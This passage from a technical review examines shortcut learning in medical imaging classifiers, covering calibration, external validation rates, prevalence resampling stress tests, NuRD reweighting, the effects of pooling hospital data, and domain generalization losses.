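Zech and colleagues plotted actual pneumonia rates against their models' predictions. A perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 1. The model trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images had a slope of 0.047, meaning that the actual rate rose about a twentieth as fast as predicted. The model trained on NIH images and tested at Mount Sinai had a slope of 10.4, so its predictions greatly understated the differences in risk. These were the most extreme slopes in the study, and they are consistent with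 the large difference in prevalence between the two hospitals. The AUCs of 0.717 and 0.695 do not reflect either problem.

Calibration can fail even when ranking doesn't get worse. The uveal melanoma review describes another model with an AUC of 0.849 internally and 0.861 on 240 outside patients, but poor calibration in the outside group. Calibration can also be poor without a change of site. Pedersen and colleagues' MedCLIP classifiers reached AUCs between 0.839 and 0.905 on new patients from the collections used to train the probes, but all were miscalibrated. The PadChest pneumothorax classifier was the worst calibrated, though its calibration curve is unreliable because there were few positive cases.

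A hospital with its own labelled images can correct much of a model's miscalibration by adjusting the outputs to its own disease rate. Those images must be separate from the test images, or the test is no longer external. Calibration also matters when researchers compare corrections, because some corrections change the prevalence in the training data. A model trained at 5% prevalence would probably overstate the risk at a hospital like Indiana, where the prevalence is 1%, even if the correction had improved its ranking of the images. The AUC alone would not show this error.

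### How often researchers run these tests

Roberts and colleagues found external tests in about one in five papers on COVID-19 imaging models, and the share is similar in several other fields. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of models that use a series of scans from each patient, found no external validation in 76.5% of 102 studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in 40 of 213 studies. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reports that 19.6% of surgical AI papers at MICCAI 2023 tested on different data, such as data from another centre or type of surgery, while 54.4% did not and the rest were unclear.

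Studies of transfer between patient populations use external validation more often, but not routinely. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covered 50 such studies, all of which had passed a quality check. Fewer than half fully met the review's standard for external or cross-domain validation.

These counts overstate how often models are tested at new hospitals, because reviewers accept many kinds of test as external. Most of the 40 brain tumour studies trained on one public benchmark and tested on another. The review's example is training on the 2020 edition of the BraTS benchmark and testing on the 2021 edition. Tests on patients from several independent institutions were rare. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, 9 of 22 studies of lung nodules had external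 validation, but several of those used patients from a different period rather than a different place. Later patients at the same hospital may still be imaged with the same scanners and markers. The median test set in that review had about 90 nodules.

Models usually score lower in external tests. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data, 24% of them by more than 10%. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six models did worse, often with the largest drops in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. Specificity depends on the cut-off, so part of that loss could come from poor calibration rather than poor ranking.

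Most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. They reviewed 173 papers on models that rely on spurious correlations and analysed 37 in detail. The corrections are also under-tested. In the studies that Musa and colleagues reviewed, the most common methods for handling a change of population were domain adaptation, which trains a network to represent images from two sites in similar ways, and transfer learning, which continues a model's training on data from the new site. The studies reported gains of 5% to 15%, but the reviewers found that external validation did not support those gains.

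## How do stress tests vary the link between hospital and disease?

A model can score lower at a new hospital for several reasons, so a stress test tries to change only the link between hospital and disease. Researchers select from existing images so that the hospital predicts the disease strongly, weakly, not at all, or in the opposite direction from the training data. The individual images and their labels stay the same, so if the score changes, the link is the most likely cause.

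### Dropping images to reach a chosen prevalence

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Pick a feature that the collection records for every image, such as the hospital, and split the patients into training, tuning and test groups.
2. Fix the overall prevalence, and the number of patients if possible, so that neither differs between settings.
3. Choose a prevalence for each hospital that averages out to the overall figure.
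4. Within each hospital, drop images at random from whichever class is too common.
5. Train a model at one setting and test it at several, including one with the link reversed. Alternatively, train a model at each setting and compare them.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, give the rule for step 4. Let $t$ be a hospital's current prevalence and $m$ the wanted one. If $m$ is lower than $t$, the researcher keeps every healthy image and a fraction $k$ of the diseased ones, which makes the new prevalence $kt/(kt + 1 - t)$. Setting this equal to $m$ and solving for $k$ gives the share of diseased images to drop:

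$$1 - k = 1 - \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence is 34.2%. Lowering it to 5% requires dropping 1 − (0.658/0.342) × (0.05/0.95) = 1 − 0.101, or about 90%, of the hospital's pneumonia images. About 1,470 of the 14,515 would remain.

If the wanted prevalence is higher than the current one, the researcher drops healthy images instead and replaces $t$ with $1-t$ and $m$ with $1-m$. Raising NIH from 1.2% to 5% means dropping about 77% of its healthy images. Matching both hospitals at 5% would keep about 56,400 of their 154,516 images and 2,820 of their 15,868 pneumonia images. Matching them at 34.2% would keep all the pneumonia images, but NIH would shrink from 112,120 images to about 3,950.

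Dropping images does not alter the ones that remain. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) gives this as a reason for using the approach on chest X-rays, since synthetic examples may not be realistic. The study resampled by age to create two versions of its training set, one with diseased and healthy patients about ten years apart in age and one with matching ages.

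### What the score does as the link changes

Suppose hospitals A and B supply 10,000 patients each, and a network learns from data in which pneumonia is common at A and rare at B. The table gives calculated AUCs for three hypothetical networks. The first two come from the earlier two-hospital example. The first detects only the hospital. The second also detects the hospital, but when given one patient with pneumonia and one without from the same hospital, it ranks them correctly 75% of the time. The third ranks such pairs equally well and ignores the hospital.

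| Test set | Pneumonia at A | Pneumonia at B | Hospital only | Lungs and hospital | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| No link (balanced) | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Reversed link | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

At a new hospital like Hospital C in that example, the second and third networks would both score 0.75, so an external test there would not show a difference between them. On the balanced test, the hospital cue hurts performance because it puts half of the cross-hospital pairs in the wrong order.

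Recent benchmarks use the same three test settings, which keep the original link between the labels, remove it ("balanced") or reverse it ("inverted"). *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) used training images in which the disease label matched a second label 95% of the time. One training set had 9,264 images in each of the two groups with matching labels and 488 in each of the two with mismatched labels. In the inverted test set, 95% of images had mismatched labels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also trained at 95% and tested at all three settings.

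*MIMM-X* (Fay et al., 2025) treats a model as having avoided the shortcut if its score doesn't drop from the validation data, which have the training link, to the inverted test set. But a network that guesses at random also scores the same on both, so the balanced score is needed to check that the model has learned anything.

Researchers also need to choose a model's settings without looking at the reversed test set. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues used a separate site where the link had intermediate strength. In one test, they resampled four public collections so that pneumonia depended on the patient's sex. The pneumonia rates for men and women were 20% and 2% in MIMIC-CXR, 10% and 3% in CheXpert, 7% and 4% in NIH, the intermediate site, and 5% each in PadChest, the test site. Across their stress tests, models chosen on the intermediate site nearly always did better than models chosen on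 the training sites, although the algorithms they compared rarely beat plain training in the test by sex. A team preparing a model for a real hospital wouldn't know which site has a link between those of the training sites and that hospital, so the results are probably better than the team could expect in practice.

A reference model trained at the test site can also mislead when the link is reversed. In a test on intensive care records, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues added a column that matched the patient's outcome about 90% of the time in training and was wrong 90% of the time at the test site. A model trained the standard way had an AUC of 0.305 at the test site, compared with 0.88 without the column. A model trained on the test site's own patients scored 0.963, but that score should not be used as a target because the model had learned that the column usually indicated the opposite outcome.

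### Zech's five cohorts

Zech and colleagues used resampling to test whether a larger difference in pneumonia rates makes a network rely more on the hospital. They built five cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. They varied only how the roughly 1,000 pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. At the extremes, one hospital had about 990 cases and the other about 10. The sampling also gave men and women the same pneumonia rate, so sex could not become a new clue. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new patients from that cohort and on patients from Indiana.

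| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC (95% confidence interval) | Indiana AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 (0.826 to 0.871) | 0.683 (0.591 to 0.775) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 (0.778 to 0.836) | 0.703 (0.616 to 0.790) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 (0.707 to 0.772) | 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 (0.839 to 0.882) | 0.650 (0.548 to 0.752) |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 (0.885 to 0.914) | 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) |

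The internal AUC rises from 0.739 in the balanced cohort to 0.899 when nearly all the pneumonia is at Mount Sinai and 0.849 when nearly all of it is at NIH. Every unbalanced cohort had a significantly higher internal AUC than the balanced one. Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.76 at both extremes, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. If each network ranked the high-rate hospital's images above all the others, its ranking within that hospital must have been about 80% correct for Mount Sinai and 69% for NIH. The pooled model also ranked Mount Sinai's patients better than NIH's, so pneumonia may be easier to detect in the Mount Sinai images.

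The Indiana AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641 as the link strengthened, which suggests that the shortcut hurt performance at a new hospital. The evidence is limited, though, because Zech and colleagues reported no significance test comparing one network's Indiana AUC with another's, and the confidence intervals of all five overlap. Their tests compared each network's internal AUC with its own Indiana AUC, and much of the widening gap between the two came from higher internal AUCs. At the Mount Sinai extreme, the internal AUC was 0.160 higher than in the balanced cohort and the Indiana AUC was 0.091 lower.

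The networks may have differed in performance at Indiana even though their intervals overlap. All five ranked the same 39 pneumonia patients, so a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing their separate intervals. The two most distant results differ by about 1.4 standard errors if treated as independent. If pairing halved the variance of the difference, they would differ by about 2 standard errors, the usual borderline for significance. All four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one, which fits Zech and colleagues' explanation.

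The study also did not include a larger reversed-link test that its data allowed. The networks trained with pneumonia concentrated at Mount Sinai could have ranked test patients from the cohort with pneumonia concentrated at NIH. This test would have had about 200 pneumonia cases instead of 39.

### Training on reweighted data

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, ran a reversed-link test on chest X-rays and proposed nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), a training method designed to pass it. A nuisance, $z$, is anything in the data whose link with the label $y$ can change from place to place, such as a site signature.

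NuRD first breaks the link in the training data. It can do this by giving each image the weight

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the overall share of images with that label and $p(y \mid z)$ is the share among images with the same nuisance. The chest X-ray test had equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy images, with 90% of the pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. If $z$ were the collection, a MIMIC-CXR pneumonia image would get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a CheXpert pneumonia image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Nine of the former then count as much as one of the latter.

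Reweighting keeps every image, unlike dropping, but a tenth of the images carry half of the weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 12,446 training images would be equivalent to about 4,480 equally weighted ones. Dropping images until the groups were equal in size would leave about 2,490.

Puli and colleagues used the outer border of each radiograph as $z$ instead of the name of the collection. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the border was 4 pixels wide. The border shows no signs of pneumonia, so a model that can predict the disease from it must be using a shortcut. They trained a network to estimate $p(y \mid z)$ from the border alone. If the network memorised its training images, it would give every correct label a probability of 1, which would make all the weights equal and leave the link intact. To avoid this, they used cross-fitting, in which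 they split the data into five parts and calculated the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four.

Reweighting may not be enough. A feature can mix the disease with the nuisance, as brightness would if it depended on both fluid in the lungs and the scanner's settings. Such a feature still helps to predict the disease in reweighted data, and it misleads when the scanner changes. NuRD's second step, distillation, therefore trains a network to summarise the image as $r(x)$ and maximises

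$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))\big] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big)$$

on the reweighted data. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, a mutual information, measures how much the label and the summary together reveal about the border, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A second network estimates it by trying to distinguish real combinations of label, summary and border from ones with the border of another image.

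Another version of NuRD removes the link by generating artificial radiographs that pair labels and borders at random. The team trained each version ten times and tested it on 400 images with the link reversed, so that 90% of the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and 90% of the healthy ones from MIMIC-CXR.

| Method | Accuracy with the training link | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|
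| Naming the collection only (calculated) | 90% | 10% |
| ERM | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |
| NuRD with reweighting | 75% | 61% |

Plain training did worse on the reversed test than guessing, which gives 50%. Reweighting raised accuracy by 24 points over plain training, far more than chance variation in 400 images could explain. Its accuracy still fell by 14 points between the two settings, so it relied partly on the shortcut. Networks trained on the generated images scored 90% on other generated images, so those images were probably too unlike real ones. Removing the border before plain training made almost no difference (39%), which suggests that the centre of the image also contains the site signature. Puli and colleagues say that the accuracy of both ERM and NuRD is too low for clinical use.

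A follow-up study, *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), kept the design but switched to cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, because models had detected pneumonia poorly even with known nuisances. It used 224-pixel images and the hospital's name as $z$. With the link reversed, ERM reached 65.3% accuracy and NuRD 81.7%.

The team also tried NuRD without hospital names. They covered the middle of each radiograph, including the heart, and trained a network to predict cardiomegaly from what remained. Its predictions replaced $p(y \mid z)$ in the weights, and NuRD then reached 78.7%. Shuffling patches instead of covering the heart gave 77.0%. Ong Ly and colleagues had used similar corruptions to estimate how much of a score came from shortcuts, while NuRD uses them to help remove the shortcuts.

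Both versions depend on someone knowing where the disease should or shouldn't appear. Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove that some such knowledge is necessary. Suppose two features predict the label equally well in the training data, and one is the disease while the other is a shortcut. The data would look the same if their roles were swapped, so a method that uses only images and labels can't tell them apart. For any such method, there is a case where it can't beat 50% accuracy on some test set, even though a good predictor would reach 90% on every test set.

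The NuRD tests are not external tests, because both collections supplied training images. NuRD's theoretical guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only sites where the link between nuisance and disease differs but every nuisance value could also occur in training. It doesn't cover a hospital with a border style that never appeared in the training data.

### A breast MRI benchmark with built-in links

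Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built training sets with the strongest possible link between a recorded feature and the label. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one university hospital, with an average of about 250 slices per scan. They trained a network to detect whether a slice contained tumour, and discarded slices close to the tumour's edge, where the answer could be unclear.

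The researchers first set aside 150 random patients for testing. From the remaining patients, they took all the tumour slices from those with one property and all the tumour-free slices from those with another. For example, they took tumour slices from 1.5-tesla scanners and tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners (tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength). The validation set had the same link between property and tumour, but the test set included both kinds of slice from each patient, so the property could not be used to predict whether a slice showed a tumour. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

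| Feature that predicts the label in training | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split, 400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical orientation of the image | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Surgery type | 0.70 | 0.74 |

When field strength or orientation was the cue, the network was almost perfect in validation but no better than guessing on the test patients. Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different randomly chosen patients and got the same pattern. A vision transformer gave similar results. The 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images look alike, so inspecting the training images would not have revealed the field-strength cue.

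The link was equally strict for every feature in the table, yet ethnicity, menopause status and surgery type did much less damage, so the harm also depends on how easily a network can detect the feature. Networks identify the source of a chest radiograph almost perfectly, so a link to hospital would probably do about as much harm as a link to field strength. Orientation is a more artificial case because the team created it by flipping images.

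Won and colleagues took both kinds of slice from 400 patients for their random split, which gave 19,252 training images. The field-strength set also used 400 patients but had only 9,562 images, because each patient could supply only one kind of slice. The smaller number of images can't explain the accuracy of 0.52, since a random split with just 6,490 images scored 0.77.

### Where resampling falls short of a new hospital

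Stress tests can include far more diseased patients than a small external collection, so their results can be more precise. The balanced cohort's internal AUC is uncertain by about ±0.03, compared with ±0.09 at Indiana. But stress tests can only vary the link between disease and a recorded factor. If a team balanced pneumonia between Mount Sinai and NIH, the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department would remain. Puli and colleagues could not build an ideal reference model for their X-ray test because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert don't record all the factors that link an image's appearance to the diagnosis. The breast MRI collection has more than 100 recorded features, but many had too much missing data, or too few patients in one group, to support a split.

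Resampling can also leave little data. Fay et al. trained one of their CheXpert models on 4,126 radiographs, less than 2% of the collection. Adding healthy images makes up for only part of such a loss. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studied tissue slides in which one hospital supplied 90% of the 100 diseased examples and 10% of the healthy ones. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased examples, the classifier partly relied on colour saturation, which varied with the hospital. More healthy examples reduced this reliance and raised the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hospital and disease. This average fell again when there were 30 healthy examples for each diseased one.

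The resampled patients may not resemble those of any real hospital. For example, no hospital with patients as sick as Mount Sinai's would have a pneumonia rate of 0.1%. Changing one link can also change other features of the data. When Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues made pneumonia depend on sex, men fell to 30% of the MIMIC-CXR images but made up 55% of the PadChest ones. Even if Mount Sinai and NIH had the same pneumonia rate, their labels would still mean different things, because Mount Sinai's follow a looser rule.

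A stress test built from the training hospitals' images contains only those hospitals' site signatures, so it can't show how a network handles an unfamiliar one. In the Cantabrian study by Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues, for example, rearranging the Fujifilm training images would not have revealed the network's failure on images from the GE machine.

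## Does adding hospitals or rebalancing the data remove the shortcut?

Two corrections change the data but not the network or its training method. A team can add images from more hospitals or drop images until every hospital has the same prevalence.

Adding hospitals has two opposite effects. The network sees more scanners, patients and body positions, so it should depend less on the details of one hospital's images. But if disease prevalence differs between the hospitals, pooling their images also lets the network use the hospital to predict disease. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses images from two collections, with pleural effusion in 40.3% of those from CheXpert and 6.0% of those from PadChest. Predicting effusion only from which collection an image came from would give an AUC of 0.69 on the pooled data.

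### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues measured which effect is larger. They used frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, with nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one DenseNet-121 on one hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital, with three random seeds each. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels make 108 settings. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals.

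Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups formed by hospital and label, such as diseased patients at the first hospital. A network that calls nearly every image healthy can have high overall accuracy but a worst-group accuracy near zero.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). This is surprising because some test patients came from the added hospital, so the larger training set resembled the test set more closely. When the team cut the pooled data to the size of the single-hospital data, the share of settings with lower accuracy rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of a second hospital came from the extra images.

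The team then checked whether the hospital shortcut caused the drops. If the disease is more common at hospital A than at B, a network that uses only the hospital would be right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for the patients such a network would get right and fell for the rest. If the networks had only become better at reading the lungs, accuracy should not have fallen for either group.

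Some of the drops in worst-group accuracy may come from a change in prevalence rather than from the shortcut. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the overall prevalence, so a network will give everyone lower probabilities, and fewer diseased patients will pass a fixed cut-off. Worst-group accuracy would then fall even if the network ignored which hospital each patient came from. For most diseases, the result was worse when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original, which fits both the shortcut and the change in prevalence. The cut-off clearly mattered for pneumonia, where the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16, far below the 0.5 that coin-flipping would give.

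Adding a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly but often hurt with pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both diseases varies widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to detect than pneumonia, so a network gains less from identifying the hospital.

### Balancing the prevalences

The team repeated the experiment after balancing each pair of hospitals by dropping healthy images only from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the prevalences matched. Pneumonia prevalence is 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 1.3% in NIH, so balancing them means dropping about 82% of the healthy NIH images. The table shows the share of the 108 settings in which the two-hospital network had lower worst-group accuracy than the single-hospital one.

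| Training data | All available images | Same number of images as the single hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital added | 43% | 51% |
| Second hospital added, prevalences balanced | 27% | 16% |

Balancing worked best where the prevalences differed most. Of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing improved the two-hospital network in 45 but made it better than the single-hospital network in only 33. In the other 14, leaving the second hospital out would have worked better.

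Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded images. Balancing did better when it didn't reduce the number of images (right-hand column of the table), which supports this explanation.

Compton and colleagues give a second reason, based on the theory behind Puli and colleagues' NuRD method. A feature such as brightness can reflect both disease and the scanner's settings. Among images that look alike, knowing the hospital can therefore still help predict the disease after balancing, but only if the hospital can't be identified with certainty from the image.

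The evidence for this explanation is thin because it rests on one label and a difference of six percentage points. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis networks' internal features with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels. The hospital is also easy to identify from the images. A network trained to do so reached 99.4% accuracy using only the central 128 by 128 pixels. Even the central 8 by 8 pixels gave 73%, where guessing would give 25%.

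All of these tests used hospitals that had supplied training data, so they don't show whether balancing helps at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues did test a balanced pneumonia cohort at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

### A rule for choosing which hospital to add

If adding data from some hospitals helps and adding data from others does harm, a team needs a way to choose between them before training. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, proposed one and tested it on intensive care records, not images. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 training stays and 400 test stays from each of 12 US hospitals. The same added data could help at one hospital and hurt at another. For example, records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

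The rule is to add the hospitals whose data look most like those of the hospital where the model will be used:

1. Train a simple classifier $s$ to tell the candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's. Its inputs are the patient's measurements $x$ and the outcome $y$.
2. Average its output over the candidate's records:

$$\text{Score} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{candidate}}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

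3. Add the candidates with the lowest scores first. A score near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means that they are very different.

At hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict which hospitals would transfer well.

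However, the score only weakly predicts how a model's AUC changes when it moves between hospitals. The correlation was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation. It ranks candidate hospitals but gives no cut-off for when to stop adding them. The type of model also matters, because even the three furthest hospitals slightly helped a neural network at hospital 443. Adding the closest hospitals had inconsistent effects on the worst-off patients. It raised the lowest accuracy in any patient subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199, though some of these subgroups were very small.

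The rule would probably fail on chest radiographs. Networks can identify the source of a radiograph almost perfectly, so nearly every candidate would score close to 1 and the ranking would mean little. The rule also needs data from the hospital where the model will be used, so it can't help a team preparing a model for an unknown hospital.

### Adding outside cancers to a screening dataset

Very few women screened for breast cancer have it, so teams have a strong reason to borrow data. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether outside cancer cases help. The main dataset came from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador and had 149 suspicious exams among 5,997. The researchers added abnormal cases from two public collections, CBIS-DDSM, which is digitised film, and CMMD,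 a Chinese collection of digital mammograms. Neither contains normal screening exams, so every healthy image in the training data came from Newfoundland and Labrador.

The network was an image encoder already trained on mammograms. The team trained only a final linear layer on top of it, then tested each version on the same held-back fifth of the Newfoundland and Labrador patients.

| Training data | AUC on local patients | Sensitivity |
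|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.737 | 0.66 |
| Local and CMMD cases | 0.644 | 0.55 |
| Local and CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 0.55 |
| Local and both | 0.620 | 0.53 |

Sensitivity is the share of suspicious images that the model flags, measured here at a cut-off chosen on the local model. All three drops in AUC are statistically significant, but the significance test treated the four views of each exam as independent, which makes the P values too small. The test patients came from the programme that supplied the training data, so this was an internal test.

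The team also used the same encoder, with a new final layer, to predict which collection each exam came from. The average AUC was 0.9998, even though the team had cropped and normalised every image in the same way. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the source of an image and away from detecting disease.

Their cross-dataset tests don't fit well with the idea that the models learned to treat outside images as suspicious. These tests added outside cases to the local test patients, so such a model should have done very well, as the COVID-19 detectors did on their internal tests. Instead, the AUCs were between 0.648 and 0.653. If the model trained with CMMD had ranked every outside case above every healthy image, outside cases could have made up only about 3% of the suspicious images for the AUC to stay at or below 0.653. Such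 a small share is hard to believe, since CMMD has 1,775 patients and the local dataset has 149 suspicious exams. A more likely cause is that each training batch had a fixed number of suspicious images, so adding outside cases left less room for local cases with the subtle findings that appear in screening.

### Studies in which more hospitals helped

*Mind the Gap* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative test of pooling at new hospitals. The team used five chest X-ray collections, the four that Compton and colleagues used plus VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, and held out each in turn. They used federated learning, which lets hospitals train a network together without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own images, a server averages the copies, and the hospitals continue training from the average.

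To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the team trained one network on 15,000 images from each of four collections and compared it with networks trained on 60,000 images from a single collection. The table shows the AUC of a ResNet50, averaged over six diseases and "no abnormality". It omits networks trained on VinDr-CXR, which had only 15,000 training images.

| Held-out collection | Worst single collection | Best single collection | Four collections |
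|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.846 (NIH) | 0.869 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.870 |
| NIH | 0.707 (PadChest) | 0.740 (CheXpert) | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.730 (PadChest) | 0.765 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.745 (PadChest) | 0.769 (CheXpert) | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.804 (NIH) | 0.824 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.828 |

Training on four collections worked about as well as training on the best single one, except at CheXpert, where MIMIC-CXR alone did clearly better. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that the same program labelled both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. A team that doesn't know where its model will be used can't tell in advance which single collection would be best, so pooling still protects it from choosing the worst. When the researchers used all available images, the pooled network beat every single-collection network at every held-out site, but it also had two to three times as many training images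 as the largest single collection.

Smaller studies found gains of about 0.01 or less. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CheXpert, NIH or both and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Averaged over five findings, their DenseNet-121 scored 0.761 after training on CheXpert, 0.698 after NIH and 0.769 after both. The gain of 0.008 over CheXpert alone may be noise, because the test set had only 293 patients and two training runs with different seeds can easily differ by 0.007. The generalization gap also grew, from 0.037 for CheXpert alone to 0.070 for the pooled data.

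Bajwa, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics*, trained a network on images from NIH, CheXpert and a hospital in Islamabad, one after another. They tested the final model only at those three sites, so its scores are internal, but they also tested intermediate models at sites not yet used in training. Further training on CheXpert raised the NIH model's AUC at the Islamabad hospital from 0.777 to 0.790, and further training on the Islamabad images instead raised its AUC on CheXpert from 0.815 to 0.825.

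The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* also links training at several centres to smaller drops in performance on external data. It cites a classifier trained on data from five hospitals whose accuracy fell by only about 1.2% externally. The reviewers call the link a qualitative observation.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where each team tested its models. At a new hospital, such as Hospital C in the invented example, the shortcut may barely change the ranking. A pooled model can therefore keep the shortcut and still gain from more varied images, as the Mount Sinai and NIH pneumonia model probably did. Compton and colleagues tested at hospitals whose signatures were in the training data, where the shortcut does affect the ranking. A better score at a new hospital is a good reason to pool data, but it doesn't show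 that pooling removed the shortcut.

The teams also had different goals. Shen and colleagues and the mammography team already had training data from the hospitals or programme where they tested, and adding data from elsewhere could dilute it. A team preparing a model for an unseen hospital has no such data to dilute, so extra variety does less harm.

The mix of diseased and healthy images in the added data also matters. The mammography team added only abnormal cases, whereas each collection in the federated study included both diseased and healthy images. The federated study may also have balanced its sites unintentionally, because its loss weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency in the training data. If each site calculated those weights from its own images, diseased and healthy images counted equally at every site, and the hospital no longer predicted the disease. The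 study would then be evidence for pooling combined with rebalancing, not for pooling alone.

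## Do domain generalization algorithms beat plain training at an unseen hospital?

A team that pools images from several hospitals usually knows which hospital each image came from, but ERM ignores that information. Domain generalization algorithms use it by adding a training rule that favours whatever works at all the training sites, in the hope that it will also work at a new one. Unlike balancing the prevalences, this doesn't require the team to discard images.

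### What each algorithm adds to the loss

Let $R_e$ be the average loss over the images from training site $e$. If the sites are equally large, ERM minimises the sum of these losses.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss at whichever training site has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_e R_e(\theta)$$

In practice, it gives each site a weight and raises the weight when the loss at that site is high.

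VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises a network that fits some sites better than others. With $m$ training sites and a number $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

A close relative, RVP, uses the standard deviation instead of the variance.

IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features that the same final prediction step can use equally well at every site. Let $s$ be the network's score for an image before the conversion to a probability. The practical version of IRM multiplies every score by a number $a$ and checks whether moving $a$ away from 1 would lower the loss at any site:

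$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(s) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(a s)}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

If the derivative is zero at every site, no site would gain from stretching or shrinking the scores.

CORAL (correlation alignment) works on the features, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before the final prediction. It compares their averages $\mu_e$ and their covariances $C_e$, which record how the features vary together, for every pair of sites:

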